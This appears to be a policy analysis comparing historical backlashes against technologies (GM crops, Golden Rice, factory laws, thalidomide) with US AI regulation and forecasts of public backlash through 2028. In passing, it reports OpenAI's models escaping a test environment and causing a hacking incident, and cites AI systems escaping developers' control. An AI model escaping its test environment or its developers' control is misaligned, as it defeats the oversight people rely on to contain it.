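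As of December 2026, the reform is law but does not yet apply. It came into force on July 16, but the old GM rules govern these plants until July 17, 2028, while the Commission writes the detailed procedures. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, point out that Europe still has no similar route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms.

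Courts could still undo the reform. Týden.cz's *Fico* (2026) reports that Slovak prime minister Robert Fico said on September 2 that his government would sue because it feared for people's health. GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, reports in *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* that Slovakia and a group of German organic breeders have both filed cases. Even if the reform survives, farmers won't be able to use the easier route until ten years after the earlier court ruling.

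### Did the opposition to Golden Rice cost lives?

Critics of the GM movement often point to Golden Rice, a rice genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of vitamin A blinds and kills children in poor countries. Scientists announced the first version in 2000, but no country approved it for farming until the Philippines did in 2021.

In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade because of the delay in introducing Golden Rice. They reasoned that a government that keeps postponing a beneficial crop must believe that introducing it would cost more than the benefits it gives up. They calculated that for India this perceived cost was at least $199 million a year. They thought that was far too high to reflect any real danger, and took it as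 a measure of the opponents' influence.

Their estimate depends on Indian farmers having a rice worth planting soon after 2000. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and his colleague Dominic Glover dispute this. The first version of Golden Rice contained too little beta-carotene to help much, and a better one appeared only in 2005. In later Philippine trials, a leading variety yielded less than the local rice it was supposed to replace. Protesters destroyed a trial plot in 2013, but that can't explain a delay of more than a decade. Vitamin A deficiency among Philippine children also fell steeply in the 2000s without Golden Rice, so the number of children it could have saved was shrinking.

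The science writer Ed Regis agrees that the protesters were not the main cause, but he blames the rules they had helped to bring about. Strict limits on field trials slowed the work of finding out which plants grew well outdoors. If he is right, regulation caused some of the technical problems. The 1.4 million figure is probably much too high for the early 2000s, when nobody had a good variety to plant. The case against the opponents is stronger since 2024, when Greenpeace and farmers' groups petitioned a Philippine court and it revoked the permit for a rice that regulators had already judged safe.

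### Why the factory law came twenty years after the Luddites

The Luddites did not get safer or fairer factories. In 1813 and 1814 Parliament repealed old laws on wages and apprenticeship that craftsmen had hoped to revive. Laws of 1802 and 1819 limited children's work in cotton mills, but no paid inspectors enforced them, and mill owners widely ignored them.

The first effective law, the Factory Act of 1833, came from a different coalition with a different demand. Richard Oastler, a Tory land agent, lived near Huddersfield, where croppers had smashed shearing frames in 1812. In 1830 he published a letter comparing child labor in Yorkshire mills to slavery. Evangelical Christians and Tory landowners, many of whom disliked the new manufacturers, took up the cause, and workers organized committees to demand a ten-hour day. In 1832 a parliamentary committee heard former child workers describe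 beatings and injuries. Mill owners called the committee's evidence one-sided, so the government sent its own commissioners, who confirmed enough of it to recommend a law.

The Luddites could not have assembled this alliance by breaking machines, because landowners feared for their own property. But people who accepted machinery could still believe that a seven-year-old should not work in a mill. The act banned children under nine from most textile mills and limited those under 13 to 48 hours a week. It also provided for four inspectors with the power to enter mills. The inspectors mattered more than the exact hours because they could now check whether owners obeyed.

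The workers' committees were disappointed, since they had wanted a ten-hour day for everyone. The economist Howard Marvel later argued that the act favored large steam-powered mills over smaller water-powered rivals, which needed long hours when the rivers were high. The historian Clark Nardinelli found that child labor in textiles was already declining and that the act mostly sped this up. The act probably helped fewer children than its supporters believed, but it did more for mill workers than the Luddites had.

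### Thalidomide and a bill that was nearly ready

In the late 1950s a German company began selling thalidomide as a safe sedative, and pregnant women took it for nausea. By the time it left the market in 1961 and 1962, about 10,000 children had been born with missing or malformed limbs and other injuries. The United States avoided most of this harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly refused to approve the drug without better evidence.

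Since 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, American law had required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. But they did not have to show that it worked, and they could start selling it if the FDA did not object within a fixed period. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959 and had introduced a bill to change this. By the early summer of 1962, his colleagues had weakened the bill so badly that he disowned it.

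In July the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story, and parents learned how close the country had come to a disaster. Congress restored much of the bill, strengthened parts of it and passed it unanimously. President Kennedy signed it that October, less than three months after the story appeared. Companies now had to prove in controlled trials that a drug worked, get consent from the patients in those trials, and wait for FDA approval. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has shown that FDA officials had been developing similar standards for years, so they knew how to apply the law.

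Thalidomide was an odd argument for this bill, because the problem with the drug was its safety, and the old law had been enough to stop it in the United States. Kefauver had mainly wanted to lower drug prices, but Congress dropped most of the measures that would have done so. Public alarm gave Congress a reason to act, but what it enacted depended on which parts of an existing draft legislators would accept.

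When scientists reviewed thousands of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962, they found that many did not work for the uses on their labels, and the FDA removed hundreds of products. But new drugs also became scarcer. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had cut the number introduced each year by more than half, and that patients had lost more than they gained. Others replied that new drugs had become scarcer in other countries too, and that patients lose little when an ineffective drug is kept off the market. Peltzman was probably right that some patients died waiting for new drugs. In 1988 people with AIDS protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster approvals. The agency sped up approvals but still required trials.

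### What separates useful rules from obstructive ones

Public anger started all of these changes, so the strength of the anger can't explain why some worked better than others. The design of the rules explains more. Four histories can't prove a general law, but they suggest that a rule is more likely to be useful under the following conditions:

- It acts on the cause of the harm. Training operators addressed what had gone wrong at Three Mile Island, while Europe's GM laws treated identical plants differently because of how breeders had made them.
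- Somebody can measure whether it works. Engineers could count reactor shutdowns and doctors could run trials. With no confirmed illness from GM food to count, Europeans could not tell whether their rules were too strict.
- Inspectors can check compliance. English mill owners ignored the laws of 1802 and 1819, which had no paid inspectors.
- The requirements stay fixed while a company is trying to meet them, and the decision has an end. Utilities could plan for a strict standard much more easily than for one that changed after they had poured the concrete.
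- Whoever can refuse permission also has to consider what refusal costs. Suffolk County could block Shoreham without answering for the pollution from other power plants. The FDA had to answer to patients who were dying.
- People who understand the technology have prepared a proposal before the alarm, or can do so soon afterwards. Kefauver's bill was three months from becoming law when the public first heard of thalidomide, whereas the ministers who blocked GM approvals in 1999 had to wait years for the laws they wanted.

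A mass movement can create the pressure to pass a rule, but it rarely creates most of these conditions. It can even undermine them, since a campaign to stop a technology altogether benefits when requirements keep changing and decisions are never final.

For AI, the conditions favor outside testing for specific dangerous abilities over rules that depend on how a company made a model. A law that covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing resembles Europe's GM laws, because it would miss a smaller model with the same dangerous ability. The threshold may still be useful, since it spares small developers and officials can check it easily, but what happens next should depend on the test results.

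Incident reporting between AI companies would be closer to what nuclear utilities did after 1979, when they shared their mistakes because they believed one more meltdown could end the whole industry. AI companies compete far more directly than those utilities did, and a company might expect to gain customers from a rival's accident. They would have a better reason to cooperate if they believed the public would punish all of them for one company's accident.

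The comparison between old reactors and existing AI models is less certain. A pause on new models would keep people using existing ones, which could be more dangerous if newer models were easier to control. But new reactor designs were safer mainly because engineers had made the same basic machine less likely to melt down. A new AI model is usually also more capable, so it may be able to do more damage even if it misbehaves less often. A legislator deciding whether to support a pause would therefore need test results for both old and new models.

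## How public pressure has changed AI rules so far

Public pressure has had a large effect on where companies may build data centers, some effect on how people may use AI, and little visible effect on how companies must test their most capable models. Most of the rules that American governments adopted or proposed in 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern. But public anger about issues other than safety has sometimes helped safety regulation by accident.

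Lawmakers rarely admit that they acted out of fear of voters, so we have to infer their motives. Public pressure probably contributed to a measure if it followed a campaign for it, or if politicians of both parties gave in. Pressure probably mattered less if experts had drafted the measure before the public cared, or if politicians weakened it while people were becoming more worried.

| Measure | Kind of rule | Status in early December 2026 | Role of public pressure |
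|---|---|---|---|
| Local data center bans and New York's statewide pause | Buildings | In force | Main cause |
| Federal law on fake sexual images | Uses | In force | Large, from victims and their families |
| California's law on companion chatbots | Uses | In force | Large, from bereaved parents |
| Senate vote against freezing state AI laws | All three | Freeze defeated in July 2025 | Some, mostly through organized groups |
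| California's and New York's frontier model laws | Frontier safety | California's in force, New York's due in January 2027 | Little sign of any |
| Trump's order on early testing of models | Frontier safety, mainly hacking | In force, voluntary | Little sign of any |
| White House Accord | Frontier safety | Signed, voluntary | Possible, alongside company incidents |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez data center bill | Buildings, tied to safety | Not passed | Uses a popular cause |
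| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Frontier safety | Not passed | Sponsors cite incidents |

The rules on building data centers are easy to trace to public pressure, since residents demanded them and officials who had welcomed the centers then changed sides. Rules on how AI is used have more often come from a few people describing terrible experiences. In 2023 a classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas. She and her mother lobbied Congress, and in 2025 the House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2. Platforms must now remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. Support from large technology companies made the law much easier to pass.

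California's chatbot law had more opposition. Megan Garcia campaigned for it after her teenage son died by suicide following long conversations with a chatbot. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, but the same day he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children.

### The Senate's vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the freeze to federal money for broadband. Forty state attorneys general objected, as did 17 Republican governors, child safety groups and musicians. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed to a five-year version with exceptions, then abandoned the deal and proposed deleting the freeze. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it.

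The opposition was weaker than the vote margin suggests. Once the deal collapsed, supporters had nothing to gain by voting for a freeze that was going to lose, and even Senator Ted Cruz, its main champion, voted to delete it. Probably few voters were following one clause of a huge budget bill. The opposition was real, as Leicht says, but much of it came from state officials defending their own powers.

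Still, the vote mattered for frontier safety. California was then considering a bill on testing frontier models, and a freeze could have made it unenforceable or expensive for the state. The child safety groups and musicians helped protect that bill because they were worried about how AI is used, although they weren't asking for frontier testing and most had no particular interest in it.

### Why California signed one safety bill and vetoed another

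Newsom had vetoed a tougher frontier AI bill in September 2024 that would have required outside audits and a way to shut a model down. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they published their report in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the first bill, revised a new bill, SB 53, to follow much of that advice. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not require outside audits. A rise in public concern can't explain why Newsom signed this bill after vetoing the first, because Pew's surveys found no growth in concern between 2024 and 2025. He more likely signed it because it was milder and had expert backing.

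New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill in June 2025 with votes from both parties. Few voters had heard of the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after getting changes that softened it, cutting the fines and bringing it closer to California's law. She took a hard line on large data centers, which many voters were fighting, and launched the statewide pause on them in 2026.

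The two state laws also resemble rules elsewhere. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills with foreign rules and finds that the same few requirements recur, including a safety plan, public disclosure of that plan and an assessment of the model's risks. We would expect this similarity if specialists were copying one another's drafts. A popular movement would probably have produced more varied and more forceful demands.

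Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* cites assessments that state laws may be badly suited to events like the July 2026 hacking incident at Hugging Face, which began when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment. OpenAI disclosed that incident to the public and to European regulators.

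### Attempts to override the states

In November 2025, Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach the measure to the annual defense bill but gave up in early December.

President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI rules his administration considered too burdensome. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them, as Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* reports. A president can't repeal state laws, so the order depends on the courts or Congress to override them. It also told officials to draft a federal law that would override the states, with exceptions for child safety and data center infrastructure.

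Those exceptions are some of the best evidence of what public pressure can and can't do. Parents and neighbors of data centers had organized, and the administration exempted the laws they supported but not frontier safety laws.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a draft House bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while barring states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would also require audits of the leading companies twice a year. That is more than California requires, so a safety advocate could reasonably have accepted the trade.

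House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups also opposed it. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Broad opposition to the industry may have prevented an audit law that safety advocates wanted, although the draft might have failed anyway and Congress can still consider the audits without the freeze on state laws.

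No national standard had replaced the state laws by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state rules to survive the midterms but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

### The data center bill with safety conditions

Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on data centers in March 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published by Sanders's office, begins with warnings from experts and industry leaders about catastrophe from unchecked AI, and covers electricity bills later.

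The halt would last until Congress passed laws that met several conditions. Gizmodo lists them:

- The government reviews and approves AI systems before their release.
- Data centers do not raise electricity prices or worsen climate change.
- Policies are in place to prevent AI from displacing workers.
- The public shares in the economic gains.

The first condition is a much stricter rule on models than any state has passed. But any Congress able to pass these laws could also lift the halt without passing them.

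### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit

Sanders went further in September with Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. According to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their bill defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Some systems already in use arguably meet the first definition.

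The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits, including deceiving humans, modifying their own functions, and helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved.

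Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that one of the six traits the bill uses to define superintelligence is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models have. If so, the bill would outlaw existing products as soon as it took effect. Sanders may want that, but it makes the bill much harder to pass than its title suggests, since few people think of ChatGPT as superintelligence.

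Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" covering only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. It would stop this work until people had better control over it, and would not need a new department or a general pause. Casar thinks some Republicans might support it. But when an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he referred to the larger bill, which, as Reason notes, never defines recursive self-improvement. The narrower bill will need a definition that distinguishes a model improving its successor from an engineer using a coding assistant, as engineers at nearly every AI company now do.

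Public pressure does not seem to have produced either proposed ban. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the sponsors cite AI systems that escaped their developers' control and the companies' unkept promises to stop if that happened, but no polls. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that Sanders urged candidates to start talking about the ban, so he was apparently trying to create public demand that did not yet exist. Casar called for his narrower ban a day after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The election was also within days, so the timing is consistent with either concern about AI or a response to public pressure.

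Some safety advocates are more cautious than these politicians. The Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar but did not endorse the ban, and its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, wanted "a more measured approach". Artificial Futures had predicted that a politician would take over the issue and demand a ban. This part of the forecast has come true, but Sanders is not an outsider, and no mass movement backs his bill yet.

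On the same day in September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed a milder bill that would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, Common Dreams reports. Later that month, Representative Ro Khanna announced a broader bill that includes a temporary ban on recursive AI, as reported in Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

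### The White House Accord

The Trump administration preferred voluntary promises. In June 2026 the president signed an order asking companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). An earlier version had allowed 90 days. Politico described the cut as a victory for the industry (quoted in Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026). The cut came while most Americans were telling pollsters that AI was moving too fast, which suggests that public unease gave the White House little reason to resist the companies. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes the policy as focused on cybersecurity and national security rather than broader safety.

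On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to refer to all AI. The signatories promised independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country is sticking to self-regulation.

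The accord had no dates until December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what the companies then agreed to do:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
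| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

A company could meet all of these deadlines before an auditor has examined any of its models, because there is no deadline for finishing the audits. The companies also hire their own auditors. Still, outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, and most voluntary pledges are harder to verify.

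It is hard to say how much public pressure contributed to the accord. The president signed it five weeks before an election and six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. But before the September alarm, the companies had already begun discussing an industry body to test models. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces those talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The vice president presented the accord as proof that working with companies was better than regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). An administration that felt strong pressure from voters would probably have wanted to look tougher.

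### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants binding rules for frontier developers but opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November 2026, he proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

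Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture". This is when an industry turns its regulator against competitors, as the American railroads arguably did. It is reasonable to suspect one of the richest AI companies of this.

The details mostly count against Sacks. The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover models that could pose catastrophic risks, and its revenue and spending thresholds are meant to capture only very large developers. The Decoder adds that it includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies could not choose a lenient one. A wait before using a stronger model would hold back the leading companies most, because they have the strongest models. Sacks has a better case about what happens later, because control over a regulator that can block training would be valuable, and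 Anthropic's experts would know far more about the subject than most officials.

Most of these ideas came before the election, since the June framework already included outside evaluation and the power to block risky models. The election may still have made Congress more willing to listen to Amodei.

### Anger, accidents, employees and China

The summer's events explain the sudden interest in frontier rules better than public opinion does. In Pew's surveys, general concern about AI hardly moved between 2023 and June 2026, so it can't be the main reason politicians acted in the ten weeks between July and September 2026. In those weeks, OpenAI's models broke out of a test, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, and Amodei publicly called for a slowdown. Altman,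 Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him.

Employees may have been especially persuasive. A politician can dismiss a frightened voter as uninformed more easily than someone who builds the models. Employees were also asking for something that could slow their own work, so self-interest explains their position less convincingly than it explains their employers' position.

Public unease may have made politicians more willing to respond, but it didn't get a law through Congress. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that in September some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards.

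Rivalry with China has probably made pauses harder to propose and testing easier. Trump told the United Nations that month that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and he opposed what he called a globalist scheme to control it. Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. But fear of foreign hackers and weapons gave the administration a reason to test models that was unrelated to voters.

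### What politicians have announced since the elections

In *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), PBS News predicts that stricter rules will follow the Democratic victories in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The winners have talked more about data centers and liability than about testing. The governors-elect have not yet taken office, and most state legislatures convene in January, so their promises are untested. A governor may also need the legislature to turn a promised moratorium into law.

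In Congress, the Democrats' early plans include rules on data centers' electricity use and companies' liability for AI products, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari wants the party's first priorities to include a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Ted Lieu, one of the party's House leaders, accused Republicans of letting the industry "run wild". Wilkins thinks moderate Democrats may not support the Sanders and Casar bill.

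The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, suggests a smaller step in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. Members of both chambers would study automated AI research together. The committee would not restrict any company by itself, but it could produce a draft law that Republicans had helped to write. Republican votes will be needed because Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. The narrow ban for which Casar hopes to win Republican support would need it for the same reason.

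### Has the fight over data centers helped or hurt safety rules?

The evidence is mixed, but it does not show that data center politics has crowded out model testing. The politicians most eager to stop data center construction have often been the most willing to restrict models too. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's data center bill would also require approval of models, and Sanders then campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. New York has both a law on frontier AI models and a pause on data centers.

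Fights over data centers may still take legislators' time away from AI testing. New York passed its frontier AI law before the pause, so it can't show that legislators would find time for testing once data centers dominated the agenda. The hundreds of data center bills that state lawmakers filed early in 2026 displaced work on testing only if some of those lawmakers would otherwise have done it, and many probably would have worked on roads or schools. A fairer comparison would count how many frontier AI bills reached a vote in similar legislatures with and without large data center fights.

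Some construction has moved instead of stopping, as Tract's project in Arizona did. It is harder to tell whether projects have moved abroad, because counts of canceled American projects don't track whether the developers built in another country instead. Location matters less for frontier safety than for electricity bills, because SB 53 regulates the developer, and a company can't escape it merely by putting its computers in another state. A large shift abroad could still weaken American regulators if another government gained more influence over the companies.

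The evidence that companies accept modest rules when they expect harsher ones is better, but it rests mostly on timing. Companies signed the accord days after the proposed ban, and OpenAI offered new commitments to towns two days after the election. The draft House bill explicitly offered companies a freeze on state development laws in exchange for audits. Modest rules can be a useful start if they create auditors and incident reports that a later law can build on. They are more likely to replace stronger rules if they come with a freeze on state laws, or if legislators treat a signed promise as a reason to stop work on a bill.

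## How likely is a mass backlash by the end of 2028?

The probability of a mass backlash against AI by the end of 2028 is about 29 percent. That figure depends on how we define a mass backlash. We count a movement only if it makes demands about AI itself, such as which models companies may release or which jobs AI may do. The campaigns against data centers mostly oppose the buildings. Without this requirement, they would arguably count already, since groups are active in 49 states and New York's government changed its policy.

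### Three movements side by side

The Luddites, opponents of nuclear power and the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) food had different complaints, but they all found something they could stop.

| | Luddites | Nuclear power | GM food in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grievance | Lost work, falling pay | Radiation, reactors near homes | Unlabeled food from a foreign company |
| Trigger | Trade slump and dear food, 1811–12 | Plans for particular reactors, later accidents | American soybeans, months after the mad cow scandal |
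| Existing networks | Craft unions, pubs | Conservation groups, critical scientists | Greenpeace and older activist groups |
| Point of leverage | Machines in unguarded workshops | Permits, building sites, referendums | Supermarkets, the council of ministers |
| Allies | Neighbors who kept quiet | Some parties and local governments | Supermarkets and five governments |
| Time from unease to organization | About five years in Yorkshire | About six years | Activists were already organized, and the first supermarket gave way in little over a year |
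| Result | Brief concessions, then repression | Stricter rules and fewer new reactors | Very few GM crops grown |

AI's opponents also have existing networks and can use building permits as leverage, though this would not change the models. Opposition to data centers took about three years to organize after ChatGPT came out, which is not unusually slow.

### Technologies that worried people without a mass movement

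We remember these three cases because opposition formed. Someone who studied only them would conclude that unease always leads to a movement. A fairer sample would include technologies that people worried about and then mostly accepted.

Louise Brown, the first test-tube baby, was born in England in 1978. Religious leaders objected, and the next year abortion opponents fought the first American clinic at a public hearing in Virginia. The federal government declined to fund research on the technique. But the clinic opened, and couples who badly wanted children were sympathetic defenders of the technique.

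Around 2003, campaigners demanded a moratorium on nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials, and newspapers ran stories about tiny robots reducing the world to "grey goo". Most people had barely heard of nanotechnology, so this case is weaker evidence of what happens when the public itself is uneasy.

Social media is the closest comparison to AI. In 2020 Pew found that 64 percent of Americans thought it had a mostly negative effect on the country, yet they kept using it. Parents won restrictions in some places, including an Australian ban on accounts for children under 16 that took effect in December 2025, about twenty years after the first big platforms appeared.

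With these three included, the share of technologies that produced a mass backlash falls from three in three to three in six. If we add microwave ovens, video games, mobile phones, animal cloning, surveillance cameras and self-driving cars, it falls to three in twelve, or 25 percent. The share depends on which technologies we list. Counting countries separately would lower it further, because Americans accepted GM food and the French kept their reactors.

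The 25 percent also covers a much longer period than the two years left before the end of 2028. If we suppose that each technology had ten years to provoke a backlash and that the risk was constant, the chance in any two years is

$$1 - 0.75^{2/10} \approx 0.06.$$

Six percent is too low for AI, because most technologies on the list never faced hundreds of organized groups. It is still a useful check on the assumption that widespread worry must produce a movement.

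### What forecasters expected in 2025 and 2026

People bet play money on Manifold and real money on Polymarket and Kalshi. Metaculus pools forecasts without betting, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with good forecasting records. The questions about AI differ in important ways across these five sources.

Manifold's *Will AI be among the top 5 most important issues for voters* relies on Gallup ratings in which voters can call every issue important. Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* depends on how many name AI as the country's most important problem, which is a much harder test. For *will AI be at least as big a political issue as abortion*, the blogger Scott Alexander said he would decide the answer himself by weighing campaign talk, money and political conversation.

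Miller's *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (2026) reported the price of a Polymarket question on AI legislation, and Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027* gives the question's wording. A law banning AI from one kind of use would count, so the question covers far more than safety regulation. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026* lists a similar Kalshi question about products built on language models. Polymarket's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027* required only one moratorium anywhere in the country to resolve yes.

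The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is the best source for restrictions on releasing models. Manifold has two questions about protests, *Will a protest attracting 100,000 participants against AGI development occur before 2030*, where AGI means AI that matches people at most tasks, and *Major protest against automation/AI dev. by 2028*.

| What forecasters had to predict | Forecast | Date | Source |
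|---|---|---|---|
| AI or its side effects, such as job loss, are a top-five voter issue before the 2028 election | 64 percent | May 9, 2026 | Manifold |
| AI is at least as big a political issue as abortion in 2028 | 80 percent | December 2025 | Alexander |
| Share of Americans naming AI or technology the top problem in January 2028 | 11.7 percent of Americans | July 3, 2026 | Metaculus |
| A moratorium on AI data centers becomes law anywhere in the US by the end of 2026 | 92 percent | May 2026 | Polymarket |
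| A federal law bans some AI systems or limits their training or use by the end of 2026 | 13 percent | May 30, 2026 | Miller |
| A federal law restricts language model products by January 1, 2027 | 32 percent | March 2026 | Solflare |
| A federal AI safety statute or executive order in 2026 | 23 percent | June 2026 | Metaculus |
| A US law requires cybersecurity around AI models before 2030 | 85 percent | June 2026 | Metaculus |
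| The US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's first public release on safety grounds | 25 percent by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 | May and June 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| At least 100,000 people join a protest against AGI before 2030 | 20 percent | December 2025 | Manifold |
| More than 500,000 people demonstrate against automation or AI by 2028 | 71 percent | September 2025 | Manifold |

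None of these forecasts accounts for the alarm in September 2026 or the November elections. The two protest forecasts are also hard to reconcile, because the larger protest looks more than three times as likely as the smaller one. That is odd, even though the questions have different deadlines and subjects and the one about automation makes an exception for small countries. Few people traded on either. In August 2025, bettors on Manifold's *What will the dominant theme(s) of the first AI protest* gave job displacement 45 percent and human extinction 5 percent, so even a huge protest would probably not be about frontier safety.

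Fortune (2026) reports Kalshi's claim that events it prices at 60 percent happen nearly 60 percent of the time. That is a reason to take Kalshi's busy markets seriously, but it gives little reason to trust the forecast from a play-money question with a couple of dozen participants.

The Metaculus forecast deserves the most attention because it matches the test for salience used here, which is at least 5 percent of adults naming AI unprompted. If 11.7 percent is the middle of the forecasters' range, they thought AI more likely than not to pass that test. They were more confident in August 2025, when the forecast in Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) was 19.3 percent. In July, however, Gallup (2026) found that less than half a percent named computers or technology.

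### How earlier predictions have done

People who predicted a backlash were mostly right about local politics. They have been less right about what decides national votes.

Darrell West wrote for Brookings in May 2025 that a backlash could reverse many of the technology industry's gains in Washington. He gave no deadline, so his main prediction is almost impossible to disprove. The Senate rejected the freeze on state AI laws five weeks after he wrote, and residents turned against data centers. But the administration stayed close to the industry, and Congress has passed no frontier safety law. West also described concern about technology as less partisan than most issues, but a gap between the parties has since opened.

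In *Political Strategy*, a collection of his essays, Leicht warned in March 2025 that large effects of AI might soon reshape policy and that nobody was prepared. Events in the summer of 2026 support him fairly well, since models escaped, employees became alarmed, and voluntary promises and hurried bills followed. His later warning that popular causes would take over a safety movement is still untested because no large safety movement exists.

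Marcus predicted that the backlash would be a major factor in 2028 and, correctly, that frustration with AI might figure in the midterms. GZERO Media expected the midterms to be the first in which AI was a kitchen-table issue. In March, Sanders and Schneier (2026) made a similar prediction in *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters*. Both predictions were partly right. AI did affect household budgets through electricity bills, and candidates advertised heavily about data centers, but Mills reports that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes. The congressional staff who told Punchbowl News in April that AI would not be a top-three issue were more accurate.

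In 2023 Alexander put the chance that AI would rival abortion as a political issue by 2028 at 20 percent. In December 2025 he conceded that he had been wrong because of a survey, but he may have conceded too soon. A commenter on the Manifold page objected that people pick AI when it is on a list, and guessed that only about 1 percent would name it unprompted. Polls since then suggest that the commenter was right.

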